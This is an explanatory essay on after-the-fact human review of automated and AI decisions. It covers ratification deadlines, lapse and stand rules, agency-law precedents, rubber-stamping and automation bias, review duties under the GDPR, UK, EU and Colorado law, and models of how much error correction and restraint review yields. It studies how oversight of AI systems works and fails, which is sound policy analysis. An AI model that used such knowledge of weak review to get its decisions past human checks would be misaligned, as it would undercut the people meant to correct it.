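# Human review of AI decisions after the fact: deadlines, public registers and whether they work as oversight

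## What after-the-fact review is and what would make it meaningful

In after-the-fact review, a person examines a decision that has already taken effect and can confirm, change or cancel it. Companies and public bodies use it to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act before anyone has looked at the case, for instance by blocking a card payment, removing a post or stopping a benefit. The main alternative is prior approval, where a decision takes effect only once a person has agreed to it. Supporters see later review as a way to keep people in charge of systems that work too fast for prior approval. Critics doubt that it corrects many errors or restrains whoever runs the system, and suspect that reviewers mostly sign off on what the system has already done.

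### A suspended payment and a 72-hour deadline

In an invented case, a welfare office runs an AI system that compares benefit payments with employers' payroll records. At two o'clock on a Monday morning, the system finds wages above the permitted limit under a claimant's name and suspends the payment due at nine on Thursday. The suspension is a unilateral decision, meaning one that an AI system or an official puts into effect without prior approval. The system then logs the claimant's name, the action, the time and the records it relied on. Under the office's rules, an official has 72 hours, until two o'clock on Thursday morning, to confirm or cancel the suspension.

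On Tuesday afternoon an official opens the entry, phones the employer and learns that the wages went to another person with the same name. She cancels the suspension, and the money arrives on Thursday as usual. If the employer had confirmed the wages, she would have ratified the suspension. Ratifying a unilateral decision means approving it afterwards, which gives it the same standing as if it had been approved in advance. The 72 hours are a ratification deadline.

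Now suppose that the official is ill and nobody opens the entry. What happens on Thursday depends on the office's rules. Under a lapse rule, a decision ends, or the office reverses it, if the deadline passes without a ruling, so the claimant gets the money. Under a stand rule, the decision remains in force, and the claimant goes without the money until somebody acts. The lapse rule makes the office bear the cost of missing the deadline. If the wages were genuine, the office pays out money that it may never recover.

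If the log has an entry for each decision, it is a register of decisions. If it also records each ruling and when it was made, an auditor can count how many suspensions officials cancelled, how many lapsed, and how many an official confirmed within seconds of opening the file. A register of systems lists only the tools in use, so a reader could learn from it that the office matches payroll records, but not what happened to anyone as a result.

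The 72-hour rule requires an official to review every suspension. An office could instead have an auditor examine a sample, say one suspension in fifty, or review a case only when the claimant asks, a right that several statutes grant. These methods miss different errors. Reviewing every decision covers everyone in principle, but it needs enough staff to keep up with a system that runs day and night. A sample gives a fair estimate of how often the system errs, but it doesn't correct errors in the cases left out. Review on request reaches only people who notice the decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to complain.

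Review can aim to correct the decision at hand, to restrain future decisions, or both. It can restrain future decisions either because the operator expects someone to find the errors or because the errors show what needs repair. A review can easily achieve one aim without the other. The official who cancels the suspension on Tuesday has corrected that decision, but if nobody tells the people who maintain the matching software, another namesake loses a payment the following week. Few claimants get money back directly from a sample audit, but a finding that a tenth of suspensions rest on mistaken identity could persuade the office to stop matching by name.

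### Ratification in the law of agency

Lawyers settled what makes later approval valid long before decisions were automated. In the law of agency, a principal authorises an agent (here a person or firm, not an AI system) to act on the principal's behalf. If the agent exceeds that authority, the principal may still adopt the act afterwards, which is called ratification. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2018) applied the standard American definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had held actual authority.

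The principal must know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. The approval must also concern a specific act. Deborah DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then accepted $25,000 from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court declined to assume that it did, because nothing in the client's paperwork showed that accepting the fund's payment meant approving the settlement. By that standard, an official who signs off "all suspensions this week" has hardly ratified any one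 of them.

Timing matters because the principal can watch how the market moves and then keep the bargain or drop it, while the other party waits. DeMott compares the power to ratify with an option that only the principal holds. A welfare office with no deadline would have a similar advantage, because it could leave every suspension in place, see who complains, and rule only on those cases. DeMott, who was the *Restatement*'s Reporter (lead drafter), quotes its general rule that ratification comes too late once it would have "adverse and inequitable effects on the rights of third parties".

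Some legal systems set a firmer limit. Section 177 of the German Civil Code, in the translation that LawEuro (2021) publishes, has a lapse rule. The other party may demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks' silence then counts as refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code by legal scholars, had the equivalent of a stand rule, under which a principal who failed to answer in time had ratified. DeMott notes that a later version reversed this. American law also allows silence to bind a principal in some circumstances. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, lists waiting too long to object as one of them, but only if the principal knows the material facts. A stand rule that applies even when no official has opened the entry drops that condition.

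Courts have held governments to deadlines of this kind. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court without the required authorisation from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before that court. The Solicitor General authorised the petition on 26 May 1994, months after the 90-day filing period had ended. The Court held that this was too late, reasoning that the Solicitor General could otherwise unilaterally extend the period by weeks or months.

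The knowledge requirement has an exception that makes the comparison with AI systems awkward. A principal who approves an act while aware of not knowing the facts is still bound by the approval. In an illustration that Ikuta takes from the *Restatement*, a principal knows that a chandelier came from an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal pays. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds*, Judge Dorothy Nelson (2019) extended the idea to a student-loan guarantor that kept accepting money from debt collectors after its own audits had noted their "improper collection practices". She held, over one dissent, that a jury could find that the guarantor had ratified unlawful calls, if only through "willful ignorance".

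In both examples the careless approver bears the consequences, which is a good reason to let the approval count. When an official confirms a suspension without reading it, the claimant bears them instead. Also, under the German rule an unauthorised contract has no effect for or against the principal until the principal ratifies it, whereas the suspension takes effect at once and somebody has to undo it.

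Proof that a reviewer knew what he was approving can also be thin. In *Wille v. Lutnick*, Judge Richardson (2025) upheld a federal rule that keeps people 50 yards away from Hawaiian spinner dolphins. A deputy official had signed the rule for publication. After opponents sued, the head of the parent agency, Richard Spinrad, ratified it and declared that he had "independently evaluated" it. The only evidence of that evaluation the opinion cites is Spinrad's own declaration. This was enough to settle the rule's legal standing, but a declaration doesn't show whether the person who signed it would have noticed a mistake.

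### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping means approving decisions without examining them closely enough to find a reason to refuse. It is hard to detect from the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes or cancels. If officials cancel one suspension in a hundred, the system may be very accurate, or the officials may not be examining the suspensions closely.

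Working conditions can lead staff to rubber-stamp decisions even when they know better. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported. Employees were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

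Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. It can affect even a reviewer who reads the whole file. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The official commits an error of commission if she sees the wrong date of birth on a payslip but confirms the suspension because the system reported a match. She commits an error of omission if the system does not mention a disability that raises the claimant's earnings limit and she does not think to check for one.

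A review that starts from a register of decisions cannot find some omissions. If the system should have referred a claimant for extra help but did not, the register has no entry for an official to review. Officials would find that claimant only by searching the cases where the system did nothing.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when staff accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, no matter who formally makes the decision. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019).

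### Five tests of meaningful review

The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions rather than being a formality. It adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the operator has the means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS applies these conditions to people who supervise a system in real time, but together with the rules of ratification they also suggest five tests for review after the fact.

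1. Somebody looks at the case. A person has to open this claimant's entry and consider it, which ticking a page of fifty entries does not achieve. Time stamps can expose a failure here, though a file that stays open for ten minutes is weak proof of attention.

2. The reviewer has independent evidence. An official who sees only the log sees the same payroll record that misled the system, and will probably reach the same conclusion. In the example, the telephone call to the employer exposed the error. The claimant's own account could have done the same.

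3. The reviewer can find errors. Evidence is of little use to someone who cannot judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The EDPS also reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. An office can measure this ability by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch.

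4. The reviewer has authority to reverse the decision. Sometimes the power is simply absent: when the UK exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied it. Sometimes it exists only on paper. Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

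5. The reviewer acts while reversal still helps. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman*, from 1897, concerned a principal who learned that an agent had exceeded his authority in buying some property only after the principal had sold it on. Since he could no longer give the property back, the court held that taking the benefit of the purchase did not amount to ratification. The welfare case has its own point of no return. Had the payment fallen due on Monday, the official's ruling on Tuesday would have restored the money, but not in time for Monday's rent.

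A review that fails any of these tests is unlikely to correct the decision under review. For restraint, the review can come later. An audit six months after a decision is too late to help that claimant, but it may protect next year's claimants if the office changes the system in response. There is no separate test for fitting intentions, which are on the EDPS's list, because an outsider can rarely observe them. When they are missing, as in Robodebt, the usual sign is that nobody looks at the cases.

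### Why people defend later review, and why others distrust it

The first argument for letting an AI system act before a human reviews its decision is speed. A thief can empty a bank account overnight, before an official arrives to approve a block. The second is that approval requests interrupt people, especially when they supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents ranging from those that need confirmation for every action to those that complete many steps without approval. Someone who must approve every e-mail, refund and file change may soon stop reading the prompts, so prior approval can also become a rubber stamp. Later review lets that person skip the routine actions and spend an hour on the one that looks wrong. It can also relieve time pressure, which makes automation bias worse according to research by Cummings (2017) that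 the EDPS cites.

Critics of after-the-fact review object that it comes after the harm. The EDPS therefore concentrates on real-time oversight, which lets an operator intervene before the output takes effect. In its example, people are arrested because a system picked them out, and officers release them after a human assessment, which corrects the record but doesn't undo the arrest. The EDPS also warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A reviewer who signs hundreds of entries a day could easily be blamed for errors that she had no real chance of finding.

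How much these objections matter depends largely on what happens between the decision and the review. A three-day delay does the claimant little harm if the payment is not due until Thursday and the official does her job. But if an AI agent has already sent a confidential file to ten thousand customers, the official who opens the register on Tuesday is too late to stop it.

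## What laws require of later human review

Several recent laws let people ask a human to review an automated decision, and some set a deadline for the answer. The laws differ on which decisions qualify, who may carry out the review, and whether the decision stays in effect during the review. None of the laws described here cancels a decision because the reviewer missed the deadline.

### Which decisions qualify

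Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has a right to obtain human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must include its own safeguards. A suspended benefit would presumably fall into this group, so the claimant in the invented welfare case would have to look in national law for a right to review.

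Organisations can use the word "solely" to argue that Article 22 does not apply to them. If an official clicks "confirm" on every suspension, the office can say that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities tried to block this argument in guidelines of 2018, which count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Under that argument the applicant would be stuck, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had formally decided nothing. The Court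 also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody invokes it.

The UK has since loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect in February 2026. These keep tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They allow other significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Later review is now one of the main protections for most automated decisions in the UK, whereas in the EU it is a safeguard for exceptions to a ban.

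The UK provisions apply when a decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other information and have the authority to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. A very low reversal rate could therefore make the regulator suspicious of an organisation.

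Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers technology used to "make, guide, or assist" decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. The technology must also "materially influence" the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts this with new, narrower Californian rules that start on the same day and apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. The Californian rules do not apply to a business if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

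When Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August, it was still undecided how much an AI output must influence a decision for that influence to be material. *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes two candidate standards. One would have counted any influence that was more than trivial. The other, which the attorney general chose in a revised draft in October, disregards an output if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

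The rules the attorney general adopted on 19 November put the burden of proof on the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the state presumes a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this by showing that the manager independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has overridden the system's output also helps. A manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples can probably meet this standard, but one who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

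In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to the October version of the presumption, which applied when the tool's output matched the final decision. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so companies would have less reason to pay for human review. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone doesn't show whether the tool influenced the reviewer. But the presumption only determines whether the Act covers the tool, and an employer that keeps a record of its reasoning has a way to rebut it.

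### How quickly, and by whom

The GDPR sets no specific deadline for human intervention. Its general rule gives an organisation one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, and up to two more months if the request is complex. An organisation that decides to do nothing must say so within the first month, give its reasons, and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so someone whose bank account was closed may still have no account when the answer arrives.

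UK law keeps the one-month rule, but it also requires police forces to review some automated decisions without a request. A force may keep an automated decision secret from the person concerned if disclosure would, for example, obstruct an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable, so people who could not know to request a review still get one.

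The EU's Platform Work Directive sets much shorter deadlines. It protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Workers' right to an explanation and a review also covers decisions that an automated system only supported, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee approve what the system recommends. If a platform restricts an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who then asks for a review must receive a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.

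If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Most review rights help only the person who complains, but the directive makes the platform also address the cause. It also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years. The staff who do this work must have the training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

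The directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, rather than relying on later review. A driver who cannot log in earns nothing from the first day, and even a successful complaint may take two weeks. But a person can also approve a termination without properly examining it, as an Amsterdam appeal court concluded about some of Uber's dismissals in 2023. The protection for oversight staff matters here because employees who fear for their own jobs are unlikely to block a driver's termination.

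Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns human supervision while a system is in use, although people often cite it as a rule on human review. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint trained supervisors with the necessary authority.

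Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the people affected no right to demand a review and sets no deadline for one. Its firmest requirement is a form of prior approval, in which two qualified people must separately confirm a system's remote identification of someone from biometric data, such as their face, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

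### Colorado's 45-day review

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes a review in far more detail than the European texts. If a system ends a household's energy subsidy on 1 March 2027, the provider has 30 days, until 31 March, to send a notice with the decision, the date it takes effect, the system's role and the main reasons. A vague reference to "internal policies" is not enough. If a risk score counted against the household, the notice must state the score and the personal data behind it.

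If the household asks for a review on the day the notice arrives, the provider must acknowledge the request within 10 days, by 10 April, and finish the review within 45 days, by 15 May. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from a lenders' trade association, notes that these limits match those in California's privacy law. They suit a request for a copy of one's data better than a dispute over a heating bill, because the household could wait 75 days for a ruling, by which time the cold weather would be over.

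The draft therefore requires the provider to pause the outcome during the review "where possible". In the example, the subsidy would resume in April, but the draft does not require anyone to restore the March payment in the meantime. The same pause applies while a company corrects wrong personal data. If the company got the data from someone other than the person concerned and has no documents to support it, the person's own statement is enough to establish that the data is wrong. This rule would have helped the claimant with the namesake, because the office would have had to produce better evidence than a payroll match.

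The draft says the reviewer should be independent "whenever feasible", meaning that she neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. She needs training, including enough knowledge of the subject to recognise when more evidence would be useful. Senior managers may not influence her decision, and the company must protect her from retaliation. She may not use automated decision-making technology to help her.

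That ban addresses automation bias directly, because the reviewer never receives a second recommendation to defer to. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of the draft, which allows her to have a faulty system repaired and the decision process run again. Presumably she can test the tool under review but cannot use it or another tool to check whether the decision was right. The ban also makes reviews more expensive, because a company cannot use software to sort through a long file.

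Under the draft, a review is meaningful if it could change the outcome, so the reviewer first has to work out what might have gone wrong. In one example, a property company declines to renew a lease because a system predicts that the tenant will not pay. The tenant shows that the records include alleged violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Rerunning the system would be pointless because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to consider the new evidence directly. In a variant, the tenant's data is accurate and her record is spotless. The reviewer then has to examine the system and, if nobody can repair it, judge the case from scratch.

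Another example involves a less demanding review. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, and the system refuses because her credit score is too low. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This check would catch a software fault, but it would miss an incorrect credit score unless the shopper found the mistake and asked for a correction. It also wouldn't reveal that the store had set the threshold too high or too low.

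The Act requires companies to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, whether a review is reasonable depends on the harm and whether it is reversible, weighed against factors such as the company's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The company must prove that a review would be unreasonable. For someone who, unlike the shopper, faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable unless it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

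The company must then explain the ruling with reasons specific to the evidence. It must also record the reviewer's identity, training and authority, the evidence available to the reviewer, the times of the review and a written justification. According to its official summary, the Act requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years. Together, the review records come close to a register of decisions, but they cover only contested cases. The attorney general could search them for signs of rubber-stamping, but the public could not because the records stay with the company. In the EU, by contrast, online platforms send their content moderation decisions to a public database.

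Much of this survived the attorney general's revisions. Staney reports that the adopted text keeps the 30-day notice, the 10-day acknowledgement, the 45-day limit and the ban on AI assistance, but does not mention whether the pause remains. Crenshaw had argued in October that the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the rules went too far. But according to the August draft, the Act also expects the reviewer to consider available, relevant primary evidence. A reviewer can hardly do that without subject knowledge and time.

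None of this can be enforced for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the law that Senate Bill 26-189 replaced (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Staney, a court order in that case has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision, and the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December.

### What silence means

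The table sets out the main requirements. The Colorado row describes the August draft.

| Law | Who starts the review | Time limit | Reviewer | Decision in the meantime | If nobody rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected person | One month to reply, up to three if complex | Someone with authority to change the decision, under regulators' guidelines | Remains in force | Remains in force; person can complain or sue |
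| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Affected person; police themselves for some secret decisions | As in the GDPR; for police, as soon as reasonably practicable | A person whose involvement is meaningful | Remains in force | Remains in force; person can complain or sue |
| Platform Work Directive | Worker | Two weeks | Platform staff; a person must decide account terminations from the start | Remains in force | Remains in force; worker can seek redress |
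| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The operator's own supervisors | None | Trained staff with authority to override | Supervisors can stop the system | No rule |
| Colorado | Affected person | 10 days to acknowledge, 45 to finish | Trained, independent where feasible, without automated help | Paused where possible | No rule; attorney general can act |

None of these texts contains a lapse rule, which would cancel a decision if the company ignored a request to review it. Ignoring the request breaks the law, but the decision remains in force, so in practice a stand rule applies. For example, a courier who asks for a review of a lost bonus and hears nothing for two weeks has grounds for complaint against the platform but doesn't get the bonus back. The German rule on unauthorised contracts, by contrast, treats silence as a refusal to approve the contract.

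Lawmakers have a decent reason to hesitate before making decisions lapse when a review is late. Most of the decisions these laws cover are refusals, and if a refusal lapsed, a bank would have to lend money because it missed a deadline. Fraudsters would quickly learn to flood the bank with review requests. This objection is much weaker when the decision takes away something a person already has, such as a benefit, an account or a tenancy. If that decision lapses, the person gets back what they had, and the company can decide again once it has examined the case.

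Colorado's pause has part of the same effect. While the outcome is on hold, delay burdens the company, which gives it a reason to finish the review. But the draft does not state what happens if the review is unfinished after 45 days, and a pause does not help an applicant the company has turned down, because putting the rejection on hold does not give her the job or loan.

### Do such laws legitimise bad systems?

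*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Some restrict solely automated decisions, an approach that includes the GDPR's right to human intervention. Others emphasise that officials retain their discretion, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green objects that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which people have not shown they can do. In the research he reviews, people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they also override it when it is right.

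He concludes from this that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none. It lets an agency adopt a dubious tool and reassure critics that an official will check the results. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Eric Loomis objected before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge had used a secret commercial formula to assess his risk of reoffending. The court allowed such scores at sentencing, provided that judges received written warnings about their limits and did not treat them as decisive. The judge's discretion helped to justify a tool whose workings the defendant could not examine.

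Green would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. That approval would cover the system instead of each decision.

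A defender of Colorado's approach can reply that a duty with deadlines and records is easier to enforce than a vague promise of oversight. A regulator can check whether the answer arrived by day 45, whether the reviewer was trained and how long the reviewer had the file open, and can act on the findings without first settling what people are good at. Violations of the GDPR's rules on individual rights can cost a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Green's proposal also leaves a gap, because even a well-justified system will sometimes confuse two people with the same name, and the person who loses money needs someone to correct the mistake.

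The reply is sound, but legal texts establish only what organisations must do, not whether doing it works. A reviewer can meet every deadline, write a specific justification and still uphold the suspension of the wrong person, and the records would show no problem. A regulator would have to re-examine a sample of cases to find out how often this happens, and none of these laws requires it to do so.

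Enforcement may also be gentler than the rules suggest. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before going to court. The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. In a letter that Crenshaw quotes, the attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Under that approach, the office is unlikely to act against a company that answers one tenant on day 60 instead of day 45, even if the tenant has moved out by then.

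## Theory: when later review can restrain a decision-maker

A review can meet every legal requirement and still correct very few errors. Simple arithmetic shows why, and several older models from economics and political science help explain when the prospect of a review changes how an operator behaves.

### How many errors a review corrects

An AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Reviewers examine a random tenth of the decisions, so about 20 of the errors come before them. They catch 40 percent of those, or 8, and it is still possible to undo three quarters of the 8. The review therefore corrects 6 errors out of 200, or 3 percent. (These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

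The general formula is

C = r × d × u,

where C is the share of errors corrected, r is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and u is the share of caught errors that someone can still undo. Here, 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.03. The system's error rate does not appear in the formula. If the system made twice as many mistakes, the same review would correct 12 instead of 6, and 97 percent would still stand.

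Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, so in principle they matter equally. In practice they differ in how much room they leave for improvement:

| Change to the example | Errors corrected, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 3% |
| Every caught error can be undone | 8 | 4% |
| Reviewers catch every error they see | 15 | 7.5% |
| Reviewers examine every decision | 60 | 30% |

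Coverage matters most in this example because it starts lowest. But even reviewers who open every file correct only 30 percent of the errors, so any further improvement requires catching more of them or acting sooner.

Reviewers can also raise r without reading more files, by choosing those most likely to contain errors. If the riskiest 1,000 decisions contain half of the errors, the same workload corrects 30 errors instead of 6. This works only if the method for picking risky cases doesn't miss the same errors as the system. A confidence score based on the same payroll match, for instance, might rate the claimant with the namesake as low-risk.

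Perfect reviewers would also produce the example's reversal rate of 0.8 percent if the system were wrong in only 0.8 percent of cases. The formula ignores reviewers' own mistakes. The sample contains 980 correct decisions, and if reviewers wrongly cancel 1 percent of them, they create about 10 new errors while correcting 6.

### What a deadline does to reviewers

An office with limited staff time has to trade coverage against catch rate. If a system makes 500 decisions a day and reviewers have a combined 18 hours a day to check them, dividing the time equally gives each decision 2.16 minutes. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, they can review only 108 decisions, leaving 392 unreviewed. Reviewing all 500 properly would take more than 83 hours of staff time a day.

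Whether 500 quick looks catch more errors than 108 proper reviews depends on the kind of error. In a quick look, a reviewer may spot a mistyped date of birth, but she will miss any mistaken identity that takes a phone call to discover.

A lapse rule with a ratification deadline at the end of each day would cancel the 392 unreviewed decisions. At an error rate of 2 percent, about 8 of these would be wrong and 384 right. A manager who sees hundreds of justified fraud blocks disappear every evening will want the reviewers to confirm them. The reviewers can give all 500 decisions a human approval by reviewing 100 properly and spending their last 80 minutes on the other 400, at 12 seconds each.

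Under a stand rule, the 392 unexamined decisions remain in force, including the 8 errors. Ignoring a decision has the same effect as confirming it and takes no time, so reviewers have little reason to work through the backlog and the operator has little reason to hire more reviewers. The neglect is at least visible in the register, where 392 entries have no ruling. Under a lapse rule, mass approval gives every entry a ruling, so it can be detected only from the time stamps.

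A lapse rule therefore restrains the operator only if two conditions hold. Confirming a decision must take some work, for example because the reviewer has to write reasons specific to the case and an auditor re-examines some of the confirmations. The operator must also be unable to reissue a decision as soon as it lapses. The operator then has to pay for the 83 hours, have the system make fewer decisions, or let most decisions lapse.

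### Formal and real authority

Even reviewers with enough time may approve decisions they have not examined. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can overrule her subordinate. But if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will approve his proposal for fear of choosing something worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

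In their model, the subordinate looks for a project to propose. With probability e he learns what every project is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. The superior makes her own enquiries and succeeds with probability E. If she does, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests match. She accepts the proposal because some of the other projects would do harm and she cannot tell which. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

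E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her enquiries. She keeps enquiring until the cost of a little more certainty equals (1 − αe)·B, which is what she gains by knowing for herself.

An AI system can take the subordinate's place in this calculation. Suppose it always proposes a decision (e = 1), and 98 percent of its decisions are the ones the reviewer would have made, while the rest are worth nothing to her. If a right decision is worth $100 to her, an independent check is worth at most $2, which is less than ten minutes of a trained official's time costs. Reviewers may therefore rubber-stamp decisions without being lazy or suffering from automation bias, and they gain less from checking as the system becomes more accurate.

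This counts only what the reviewer and her employer have at stake. If a wrong suspension costs the claimant $1,000, a check that finds every error would be worth $20 per case to claimants, but claimants don't decide how long the official spends on the check.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior with more subordinates learns less about what each is doing, and that she investigates less thoroughly when a decision is urgent. If her interests and the subordinate's match closely enough, she approves without checking. In their model of urgency, the project earns nothing until she agrees, so waiting loses money. After-the-fact review avoids this loss because the decision is already in effect, so a reviewer could take a week over a difficult case. A short ratification deadline removes this advantage.

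They analyze later review directly, calling it "ex post validation". The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the superior can stop the project afterwards at a cost. She does so only if she gains more from the better alternative than switching costs her. If reversing a decision costs an office $60 in staff time, the office will reverse an error that costs it $200 but not one that costs it $40. The claimant's loss doesn't affect this choice unless a law or a fine makes the office pay for it.

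The model's main argument for leaving subordinates alone fits AI systems badly. It is that a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. A payroll-matching program runs the same way after an official has cancelled its suspensions, although the people who maintain it may put in less effort.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves by not proposing what they expect a superior to refuse. Similarly, a low reversal rate may arise because the system is accurate, because reviewers are careless, or because the operator has stopped the system from making the kinds of decision that reviewers would cancel. In the third case, the review is working well.

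### The chance and cost of getting caught

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer monitoring makes people behave better. The standard account of such cases comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh their gain against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. In the simplest version, an operator follows the rules if the gain from breaking them is smaller than p × F, where p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty.

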